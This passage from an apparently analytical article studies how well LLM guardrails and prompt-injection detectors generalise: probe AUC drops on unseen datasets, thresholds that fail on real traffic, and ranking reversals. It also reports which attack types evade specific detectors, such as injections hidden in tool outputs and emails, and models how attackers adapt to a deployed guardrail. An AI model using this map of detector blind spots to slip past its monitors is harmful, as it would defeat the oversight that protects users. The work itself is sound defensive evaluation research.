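For the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on a new dataset. This means the probe scored the benign prompt as more harmful in about one of every 250 benign-harmful pairs in the first test and one of every 11 in the second. Across four language models, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Official test sets from the same sources as the training data did not reveal this drop, since AUC on them was 0.997. *False Sense of Security* found that the accuracy of such probes was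 above 98% on familiar data and fell by 15 to 99 points on new data.

The figure of 0.912 needs some care, because it pools the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers (Fomin merged two password datasets). If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, some pairs will be in the wrong order even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Detection rates for individual datasets avoid this problem. These are the rates for the Llama probe on the six datasets that contain only attacks, each left out of training in turn:

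| Dataset left out | Kind of attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in the output of software tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% |

The average detection rate across the six datasets is 73%, but the standard deviation is 21 points, so the average is a poor prediction for a seventh dataset. Knowing the kind of attack isn't enough to predict the rate either. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet their detection rates differ by 48 points. The rates also depend on the language model. A probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

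A new family of attacks could be even harder to detect, because leaving out one dataset often leaves a similar one in the training data. When Fomin left out whole categories instead of single datasets, detection of harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the probe was no longer trained on AdvBench when it was tested on HarmBench, or the reverse. Detection of jailbreaks fell by only one point.

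### Why standard remedies did not close the gap

Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts. A classifier can therefore do well in cross-validation by learning to recognize each dataset. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

Seven standard remedies changed overall performance on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Three of them reweighted the training prompts, either to reduce the influence of large datasets or to balance the kinds of attack, and all three made performance slightly worse. This doesn't refute the transport formulas, because Fomin's weights were meant to produce a better classifier, while transport weights adjust an existing classifier's test results to match a particular target. The 96.6% figure is a better reason to doubt such an adjustment, because datasets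 that are so easy to tell apart have little overlap. This matters because some of the features that separate the datasets also affect the probe's errors. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identified the datasets, accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference overall.

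The cause of the gap remains uncertain. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to be shortcuts, useful only when certain datasets were in the training data, but deleting them changed AUC by only 0.1 points. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) had more success by following each prompt with a short instruction asking the language model to classify it. This raised average AUC on left-out datasets by up to about four points, though they don't claim to have closed the gap. The instruction worked almost as well when it called the two classes "A" and "B" as when it called them "malicious" and "benign".

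### From benchmark to benchmark

Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures transport from a group of benchmarks to another benchmark. Real attacks could be closer to or further from the training data than the left-out dataset is. Fomin warns that the test will understate the loss in deployment if the datasets share a methodology, as public ones often do, and that it may be too optimistic or too pessimistic if the datasets don't represent a product's traffic.

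The test also evaluates a method of building classifiers rather than a finished guardrail. Fomin trained a new probe for each left-out dataset, so a vendor who trained on all the data would ship a probe that none of those tests covered. A bank that buys a guardrail can't retrain it, so it can only look for test datasets that the vendor didn't use, which is difficult when the vendor doesn't publish the training data.

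Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, ran a simpler version of the test that keeps each classifier fixed. They trained several on one group of datasets and tested them on unused prompts from that group and on a second group. These are the results for a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, with false alarm rates calculated from the published figures:

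| | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.996 | 0.976 |
| Detection rate | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| False alarm rate | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Precision | 97.8% | 53.3% |

AUC barely changed and detection fell by five points, but the false alarm rate rose about sevenfold. Precision fell both because of the extra false alarms and because harmful prompts were rarer, making up 3.5% of the new set compared with 16% of the familiar one. If both error rates had stayed the same, the rarity of harmful prompts would have lowered precision only to about 89%. The extra false alarms account for most of the remaining drop.

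### Thresholds on real users' prompts

Developers usually set a guardrail's threshold so that it flags a fixed share of some benign prompts, such as 5%. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond AUROC* whether that share stays at 5% on real user traffic. They studied four detectors that use a language model's internal activity and one that detects unusual text, each on four language models.

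They set the thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then ran the detectors on benign prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, taken from ToxicChat. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of stored benign and malicious examples. Its false alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model, rather than 5%.

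A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but the researchers calculated that chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. Thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat also produced fewer false alarms than those from Dolly. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, the Dolly thresholds produced false-alarm rates above the 5% limit in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model.

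MTK's problem arises partly because some of its stored benign examples also come from Dolly. The researchers excluded those exact prompts from the test, but other Dolly prompts still got unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. This resembles contamination, but it corrupts the threshold rather than the detection rate.

Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought MTK's false alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but also made it miss more attacks. Another detector, a linear probe on Llama-2, showed the same tradeoff. With the Dolly threshold, it caught an average of 95.4% of attacks across 12 families but flagged 19.8% of the benign ToxicChat prompts. With the ToxicChat threshold, it caught 70.5%. A vendor could have published the 95.4% detection rate next to a false alarm rate of 5%, and both would have been accurate for the prompts used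 to measure them, but no single threshold achieved both on real traffic.

Text that software produces can cause even more false alarms. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested detectors that screen what an AI agent receives from its tools, such as calendar entries and order records. At its default threshold, Protect AI's injection detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in one simulated environment and 66.9% in another. An agent's developer could not have predicted these rates from the detector's false alarm rate on prose.

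### High AUC, few attacks caught

Once the false alarm rate is under control, AUC might seem a fair guide to how many attacks a guardrail will catch. Tehabsim and colleagues show that it can be a very bad one. These are some of MTK's results with thresholds from ToxicChat and a 5% budget:

| Language model | Kind of attack | AUC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Written by another language model | 0.936 | 76.8% |
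| Llama-2 | Template with an added suffix | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama-2 | Translated requests | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3 | Template with an added suffix | 0.918 | 0.2% |

The first two rows have almost the same AUC, but the detection rates differ by 65 points. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no product could use. If every attack in a family gets the same score and 8% of benign prompts score higher, AUC is 0.92. A threshold that allows 5% false alarms then catches none of the attacks, and one that allows slightly more than 8% catches them all.

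Something close to this happened on Llama-2, where detection of the suffix attacks rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A detection rate this sensitive to the threshold is unlikely to transport even if the attacks stay the same, because a small change in benign traffic, followed by a routine threshold adjustment, could move it from one extreme to the other.

Detection fell under a stricter limit on false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, each of the four detectors that read internal activity caught at most 41.6% of attacks on average across the 12 families on every language model, although average AUC reached 0.962.

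Changing the stored examples can improve detection of one attack family and worsen detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts resembling the suffix attacks, and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of the suffix attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average detection rate for the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered detection of the suffix attacks and cut the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. An evaluator therefore has to measure every family again after such an update.

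These tests used published attacks from people who weren't trying to evade these detectors. ToxicChat and WildChat are also only stand-ins for a given product's traffic. A bank would need a sample of its own customers' prompts to set a threshold that gives the false alarm rate it wants, but it would not need any new attacks. The false alarm rate is therefore much easier to transport than the detection rate.

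### From an F1 of 1.000 to zero

In *GuardNet*, the F1 of Protect AI's injection detector fell from 1.000 on a test of only 50 prompts, which a language model had generated for the study, to 0.000 on JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* attributes the drop to memorisation and states that the detector failed to generalise to attacks published after its release.

Memorisation might explain the perfect score, but the zero probably comes from testing the detector on plain harmful requests. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector for prompt injections in English, and lists jailbreaks among the things the detector doesn't catch. By that definition, JailbreakBench's requests contain no injection, so letting them through is correct. In the selection diagram, this is a change in harm policy between the two tests.

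Fomin's results for the same detector support this reading:

| Kind of attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Password extraction | 100% |
| Jailbreaks | 73.6% |
| Injections hidden in other material | 8.0% |
| Plain harmful requests | 0.0% |

The last row covers AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench dates from 2023, before this version of the detector, so the detector can't have missed all of those attacks because they were too new. It did better on jailbreaks than its model card suggests, perhaps because many of them tell the model to ignore its instructions. Among the attacks it was built to detect, it did worst on hidden injections. Protect AI reports a detection rate of 99.7% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used in training, so even a large test on held-out datasets can fail to reveal such a weakness.

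The zero is also partly an artefact of scoring. The table in *GuardNet* is supposed to give each classifier's best F1 across all thresholds. Half of the JailbreakBench prompts are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would have a detection rate of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667. A complete search would therefore have found an F1 of at least 0.667. The detector's AUC was 0.600, which is weak but better than chance. The paper's own guardrail had a best F1 of 0.714, only a little better than flagging everything, at a threshold where it flagged 53% of the benign prompts.

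Nobody appears to have compared how often Protect AI's detector catches attacks from its training data with how often it catches similar attacks that weren't there. Liu made that comparison for PIGuard, whose developers published its training data. That data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, and PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of the 53 and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. The comparison is rough because the second group has only nine attacks, but it gives no sign that training on an attack's text helped PIGuard detect it in new surrounding material.

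Training on the same form of input seems to matter more. PIGuard's training data also included complete emails, tables and code answers from the BIPIA benchmark, with attacks inserted. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on each benchmark, PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA attacks whose text it had never seen. On AgentDojo, which hides attacks in tool outputs, it caught 2.1%. A search for copied attack text would have found no contamination in those BIPIA attacks, even though PIGuard had trained on data from the same source.

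### Confidence on missed attacks

A guardrail that fails on new attacks would do less harm if its scores on them indicated low confidence. In *Confidently Wrong* (June 2026), Biswas tested this with Protect AI's detector and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. For each model, Biswas set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts in a standard injection dataset, then kept it fixed for other kinds of text.

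The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. All three detectors did well on jailbreaks but missed 69%, 69% and 97% of the injections that sat inside emails and tables and changed how a model would respond without containing anything harmful. Protect AI's detector flagged documents without such an injection more often (39.7%) than documents with one (30.7%).

Biswas defines severity as a detector's average confidence that the attacks it missed are benign, where confidence is one minus the estimated probability of an attack. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every case with enough misses to measure, largely because the thresholds were so low (between 0.004 and 0.028). A detector with a threshold of 0.028 misses an attack only if the attack scores below 0.028, so severity can't be below 0.972. The number of attacks that scored below the thresholds is more informative.

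Calibration error, a common check on a detector's confidence, would not have revealed the problem. It measures how far the detector's probabilities are from the actual frequency of attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, it was only 0.062 on a set of 60 harmful injections and 778 benign documents. But attacks are so rare in this set that a useless detector giving every document a probability of zero would have an error of only 60/838, or 0.072. On the attacks alone, Prompt Guard 2's probabilities fell short of 1 by an average of 0.907. This second figure isn't calibration in the usual sense, since even a well-calibrated detector will give some attacks a low probability, but it does show that the detector gave the attacks low probabilities on average.

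The same high miss rate can have different causes. Biswas also asked a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge the same texts. It missed 80.5% of the injections that change a model's behaviour, although its AUC on them was 0.909. It also flagged only 0.1% of benign documents instead of the intended 1%. The fixed threshold was too strict for this kind of text, so a looser one might catch many of the missed attacks. Protect AI's detector had an AUC of 0.424 on these injections, which is below chance, and no choice of threshold would make it useful for detecting them.

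Human review of uncertain cases wouldn't help much with that detector either. Suppose a product blocked every document with a score above 50% and sent those between 3% and 50% to a person. The 69% of behaviour-changing injections that Protect AI's detector missed all scored below 3%, so they would have reached the language model without review.

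## Do rankings of guardrails carry over when accuracy does not?

A buyer choosing between two guardrails may only need to know which one will catch more new attacks. A benchmark can show this even if both detection rates later fall, as long as the new attacks affect both guardrails in much the same way. Image classifiers have often kept their order on new test sets, but the evidence that guardrails do is weaker. Young's nine guardrails form 36 pairs, and in 23 of them the guardrail that caught more public attacks also caught more new ones, compared with about 18 expected by chance.

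### What a comparison requires

For guardrails A and B, let d(z) be A's detection rate minus B's among the harmful source prompts in stratum z. If d(z) is the same in the target, then

target difference = Σ P(Z = z | Y = 1, S = 0) × d(z).

This condition is weaker than exchangeability for each guardrail, because both detection rates can change as long as the gap between them does not. The evaluator needs to adjust only for covariates that the gap varies with. Prompts that both guardrails catch or both miss cancel out, so the gap depends only on prompts where they disagree.

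In the table below, guardrail A is the one from the earlier example of direct and professionally framed requests, and B and C are invented competitors. Direct requests make up 80% of the benchmark's attacks and 30% of the target's.

| Guardrail | Direct requests | Framed requests | Benchmark | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 84% | 56.5% |
| B | 85% | 30% | 74% | 46.5% |
| C | 85% | 60% | 80% | 67.5% |

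A leads B by 10 points on the benchmark and in the target. Framing is an error modifier for both guardrails, but it does not change the gap between them. Suppose new wording then lowers both guardrails' rates on framed requests by another 20 points. A's rate in the target drops to 42.5% and B's to 32.5%. Reweighting would still predict 56.5% for A, which is 14 points too high, but A would still lead B by 10 points.

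A leads C by 4 points on the benchmark and trails it by 11 in the target. A is 10 points better on direct requests and 20 points worse on framed ones, so it loses its lead once framed requests exceed a third of all attacks. An evaluator who can't estimate the target's mix precisely may still know whether framed requests exceed a third. If one guardrail leads in every stratum, no change in the mix can reverse the ranking, but new wording could if it lowers the leader's accuracy more than the other's.

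Guardrails keep their ranking if the same increasing function relates each one's catch rate on the benchmark to its catch rate on the target attacks. They don't all have to lose the same number of points, which is unlikely when their benchmark rates are far apart. A guardrail that catches 20% of benchmark attacks can't lose 30 points, but one that catches 90% can.

### The order of Young's nine guardrails

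Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation is 0.10 between accuracy on Young's public prompts and accuracy on the new ones. It is about 0.57 between the two detection rates, which leave out benign prompts and so remove the effect of the mix of harmful and benign prompts. The 0.57 is based on the assumption that each guardrail judged the 10 new benign prompts as accurately as it judged benign prompts overall.

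| Guardrail | Detection, public | Detection, new | Rank by public accuracy | Rank by public detection | Rank on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 30% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 84% | 38% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 83% | 44% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 49% | 23% | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 49% | 19% | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59% | 50% | 6 | 4 | 1 |
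| ShieldGemma-9B | 34% | 25% | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 50% | 48% | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 22% | 19% | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The ranks on the new prompts are the same by accuracy and by detection rate, because nearly all of those prompts are harmful.

LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B cause most of the disagreement in the raw figures. For the other seven guardrails, the correlation is 0.68 by accuracy and 0.61 by detection rate. These two wrongly flagged more than a third of all benign prompts, which lowers their accuracy a lot on the public set but hardly at all on the new one, which has few benign prompts. Their high ranks on the new prompts may therefore reflect how readily they flag more than how well they recognise new attacks. A fair comparison would first set every guardrail to the same false alarm rate, which is impossible with verdicts alone.

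Nine guardrails are too few to establish much. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.57 would still occur about one time in eight, and a rough 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.89. The correlation also depends on how several near-ties are ordered. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, Nemotron-Safety-8B and ShieldGemma-2B are within two points of each other on the public attacks, and reordering just those three gives correlations from 0.37 to 0.60.

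Some individual comparisons are clearer. LlamaGuard-3-1B beats the larger LlamaGuard-3 model by 37 points on public attacks and 31 on new ones, so that order carried over, though the 1B model also raises far more false alarms. ShieldGemma-2B beats ShieldGemma-9B by 15 points on public attacks but is level with it, or slightly behind, on new ones. The order of the three best guardrails on public attacks reverses on new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B is 8 points ahead of Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B on public attacks and 14 behind on new ones. That deficit is larger than the sampling margin of about 11 points, but it could be as small as 7 points if the two guardrails handled the 10 new benign prompts very differently.

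Young compared guardrails prompt by prompt using McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which two guardrails disagree, but the published results cover the whole set of 1,445 prompts. Running the same test on just the 135 new attacks would tell us more about how the guardrails rank on them than total scores can, because it ignores prompts that are easy or hard for both guardrails.

### Accuracy on the line

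The best evidence that rankings carry over comes from image classification. Models did worse on the rebuilt test set described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), but they mostly kept their order. On one version of the test set, none of the top 13 models moved by more than one place, even though adjacent models were often only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points apart.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general this is. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on test data from the training distribution with its accuracy on data from a different distribution. They plotted both accuracies on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On that scale, the models often fell along a straight line. The line accounted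 for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models on the rebuilt test set, and 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite images from later years.

Models can fall on such a line and still lose large and unequal amounts of accuracy. If a change of data takes one unit off every model's probit score, a model at 97.7% drops to 84%, one at 84% drops to 50% and one at 50% drops to 16%. The ranking stays the same even though the accuracies do not carry over. If guardrails behaved this way, an evaluator could test a few of them on new attacks, fit the line and predict the accuracy of the rest.

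Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On images of tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. On photographs of wildlife, models that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the wildlife data. The wildlife exception matters for guardrails because guardrails from different companies have learned from different data, whereas the models in each comparison, apart from such pretraining, had all learned from the same source data.

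In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset at the same scale as ImageNet but as unlike it as they could. It has 1,000 classes unrelated to ImageNet's, and software picked the images from the web by their captions, with no human labelling. They trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked identically on both.

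ImageNot is a striking result, but it compares designs after retraining them on the new data, whereas a bank buys a finished guardrail that isn't retrained on new attacks. The equivalent test for guardrails would be to retrain each company's design on the new attacks and then see which did best.

### Shifts that reverse the order

The line may reflect the choice of test data rather than the models. A model can raise its score with shortcuts that may not work outside its training data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which new data would expose reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the popular test sets they examined still produce a line. They conclude that shortcuts still work on those sets, which therefore can't be used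 to test whether a model relies on them.

For guardrails, alarming words could be such a shortcut. The guardrail that relied on them most would do well on a benchmark full of them and lose the most accuracy on attacks that avoid them. The reversal among Young's top three fits this explanation but also fits contamination and several other explanations.

A strong overall correlation can also hide reversals within the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and searched the new data for subsets on which the models with better source accuracy did worse. For detecting toxic online comments, a task close to a guardrail's, they found such a subset of 25,000 comments, nearly half of the new data. For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over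 all the new images and −0.60 over a subset of about three-quarters of them. For drawings of objects, the largest subset with a clear reversal made up only 6% of the new data.

They searched for reversals, so they would find some by luck, but they checked each subset on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversals. Picking the examples furthest from the training data in an embedding didn't find reversals either. An evaluator therefore can't rule out a reversal by checking that new attacks look similar to the benchmark.

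In a further test directly relevant to guardrails, general-purpose vision-language models that the researchers had not trained on the source data still showed strongly positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, on the same image subsets. This suggests that the reversals come from what models learn by training on the source data. The researchers warn against interpreting this result as robustness, because these models may already have seen all of the public images.

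Mislabelled training data can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. Ovalle and colleagues found that safety data has many disputed labels.

### Twelve algorithms, two hospitals

Rankings carried over better in a recent medical study. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, rebuilt 12 algorithms that make predictions from patients' records and tested them on two hospital datasets. Each dataset had ten tasks designed by experts and ten generated at random by software, giving four combinations of dataset and task type. Between any two of these, 76% to 92% of the 66 possible pairs of algorithms kept the same order, compared with 64% of pairs for Young's guardrails when ranked by detection rate.

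One algorithm ranked first in all four settings and the same three ranked last, but the order in between changed. Averages hid some variation, since individual tasks reversed between 8% and 17% of the overall comparisons in their setting. Pollet and McDermott call their conclusions across datasets preliminary because they had only two datasets.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found the same pattern when it ranked 13 language models by how often they gave unsafe answers. Six models kept nearly the same rank across benchmarks and scoring methods. The other seven, in and around the middle of the ranking, moved by several places, and one of them, a model adapted for finance, moved across nine. The order is least reliable among products of similar quality, which are the ones buyers usually compare.

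Rankings can show no overall agreement if the benchmarks test different things. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and measured the agreement among the four rankings at 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the benchmarks and the safest on a third, which tests resistance to injected instructions. Guardrails could similarly rank in a different order under a different harm policy.

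### Predicting one category from another

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) presents a way to predict how easily attacks succeed against a language model without running the full set of attacks. The method sends the same few prompts to many models, converts the answers into embeddings and places models with similar answers close together on a map. It then estimates a new model's attack success rate from those of its nearest neighbours.

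With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, the best method identified the most susceptible quarter of the models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. It combines the map with the direct results of the 50 prompts, and gives the direct results about 73% of the weight. The map alone reached 0.87. Maps built from one category of harm also helped predict success rates in every other category, and maps built from harmless prompts worked about as well as those built from a typical harmful category.

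This is encouraging for anyone who has to screen many models, but the method predicts an untested model's success rate in a category by averaging its neighbours' known rates in that category. No model has a known rate for an attack that nobody has written, so there is nothing to average. The categories also differ in the subject of the harm, while all the prompts come from one collection. The outcome is whether a language model refuses, which may not follow the same pattern as a classifier's verdict. The method could be more useful just after a new attack appears, when an evaluator has tested a few guardrails on it and wants to estimate the rest.

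### Unequal preparation

Neither study covers guardrails trained on the benchmark itself. Pollet and McDermott trained every algorithm on the same records for each task and tested it on other patients. Guardrail developers choose their own training data, so one guardrail may have been trained on half of a public benchmark and its competitor on none of it.

This kind of exposure raises only one guardrail's score, so it can reverse a ranking. The earlier guardrail detects 85% of attacks on a contaminated benchmark but 70% of fresh attacks from the same source. A competitor with no exposure detects 78% of both. The contaminated guardrail therefore scores 7 points higher on the benchmark and 8 points lower on fresh attacks. If both guardrails had been exposed to the same prompts and gained equally, the gap between them would be the same on the benchmark as on fresh attacks.

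A developer can also gain an advantage without using any test prompts. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that training on material relevant to a test's task distorts comparisons between language models, but they don't regard such training as malpractice. A guardrail developer who trains on thousands of forum jailbreaks is doing the job properly, but the guardrail will also place higher in any ranking based on forum jailbreaks.

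Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after giving every model the same training for each benchmark. On average, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before this training and 88% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from differences in what the models had been trained on.

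Equal training can't make a published guardrail ranking carry over, however. It shows which model is the best one to train further, but a bank needs to know which finished product to install. It also requires access to the models' weights and to training examples for the task, and no examples of next year's attacks exist yet.

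## What happens when attackers respond to the guardrail?

The transport formulas average a guardrail's errors over the target's mix of prompts and assume that this mix would be the same whichever guardrail a bank installed. That assumption is reasonable if attackers ignore the guardrail. If they change their prompts to get past it, each guardrail has its own target population and needs its own set of weights.

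*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) considers whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers follow a procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model, their inputs come from a fixed distribution that the defender can sample and train on. No such distribution exists if the procedure depends on the model's parameters. A benchmark fixes its attacks in advance, so it measures how the guardrail does against attackers who can't adapt to it, although attackers in deployment can.

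### A target for each guardrail

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a notation for predictions that change what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank charges higher interest rates to customers with a high predicted risk of default, and the higher rates make them more likely to default. A distribution map, D, maps each possible model to the distribution of cases that results from deploying it. For guardrails, D(f) is the distribution of prompts that a product receives once it uses guardrail f.

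Let R(f, D(e)) be the error rate of guardrail f on the traffic that follows from installing guardrail e. If e is the guardrail in use today, then

R(f, D(f)) = R(f, D(e)) + [R(f, D(f)) − R(f, D(e))].

The left side is f's error rate after deployment. The right side is the sum of its error rate on today's traffic and the change that deployment causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call this equation a tautology, but it separates two quantities that a single score does not distinguish. Even a perfect transport from a benchmark to today's traffic estimates only the first of these, R(f, D(e)).

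The earlier guardrail, f, detects 95% of direct requests and 40% of professionally framed ones. Suppose that today's attacks are evenly split between the two. Its detection rate is then 0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 40% = 67.5%. After the bank installs f, attackers notice that direct requests rarely work, and the split becomes 10% direct and 90% framed. The detection rate falls to 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 40% = 45.5%, although f still catches each kind of attack as often as before. It now misses 54.5% of attacks, up from 32.5%, and the 22-point increase comes from the attackers' response.

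A competitor, g, detects 50% of direct requests and 85% of framed ones, so it also scores 67.5% on today's traffic. Attackers who face g have a reason to move the other way, say to 80% direct and 20% framed:

| Traffic | Detection by f | Detection by g |
|---|---|---|
| Today (50% direct, 50% framed) | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| After installing f (10% direct, 90% framed) | 45.5% | 81.5% |
| After installing g (80% direct, 20% framed) | 84.0% | 57.0% |

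The bank should compare 45.5% for f with 57.0% for g, which are in different rows. If it has already installed f and tests g on last month's logs, it will see g ahead by 36 points, but switching would gain only 11.5 points. If it has installed g and tests f, it will see f ahead by 27 points, but switching would lose 11.5 points. Each guardrail looks better on traffic from attackers who have adapted to the other. Running both on the same prompts is normally the fairest way to compare them, but it gives the wrong answer here.

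Reweighting still works in this example if the evaluator knows the map. If the benchmark is evenly split, direct and framed requests get weights of 0.2 and 1.8 for f, and 1.6 and 0.4 for g. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes maps of this kind, in which deployment changes the proportions of groups but not the groups themselves. Reweighting would fail if attackers also reworded their direct or framed requests.

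### How far attackers move

To predict the new mix, an evaluator needs a theory of how attackers choose. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model the choice as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who may then alter an input at some cost. For an original input x, the Contestant picks the input y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y),

where f(y) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected Contestant changes the input only if an acceptable one costs less than 2 to reach. Costs limit the response. A spammer whose message links to malware can remove the link, for example, but the message then loses its purpose.

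In the worked example, an attacker who switches from direct to framed requests raises the chance of getting past f from 5% to 60%. The switch is worthwhile if its drawbacks for the attacker amount to less than 55% of the value of getting through. The shift from an even split to 10% direct and 90% framed would happen if this were true for four in five of the direct attackers.

This model assumes that attackers know the classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies the case where the Contestant has to estimate it from data. Keeping a guardrail secret may slow attackers down, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that perfectly rational agents respond to a rule in sudden jumps, which often don't match real behaviour.

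Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a less calculating response, in which rejected loan applicants swap some of their details for those of other applicants chosen at random. A simple version for prompts is that every blocked attacker copies the kind of attack that a randomly chosen attacker used. The new share of direct requests is then

0.50 × (1 − 0.95 + 0.675) = 36%,

where 0.675 is the share of all attacks that f blocks. Detection falls to 59.9%. These attackers know nothing about the guardrail except that it blocked them, and they still lower its detection rate by almost eight points. The same benchmark results are therefore compatible with 67.5%, 59.9% or 45.5% after deployment, depending on what the evaluator assumes about attackers.

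How much attackers respond also depends on how widely the guardrail is used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published forecasts change the economy they describe, and that a monopoly forecast would change it more than one of several competing forecasts. A guardrail on one small bank's assistant may hardly affect what attackers write, since many of them will bring prompts made for popular chatbots. A fixed target could be a good approximation for that bank, but it would be a poor one for a guardrail built into a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

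### What a limit on the response would buy

Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

W(D(f), D(e)) ≤ ε × ‖f − e‖.

Here ‖f − e‖ is the distance between the models' parameters, and W is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is 0, the target is fixed and the ordinary formulas apply. Otherwise, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a bound on the error after deployment:

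R(f, D(f)) ≤ R(f, D(e)) + L × ε × ‖f − e‖,

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a case. With this bound, an evaluator could limit a new guardrail's error using only traffic from the old one, before any attacker had seen the new one.

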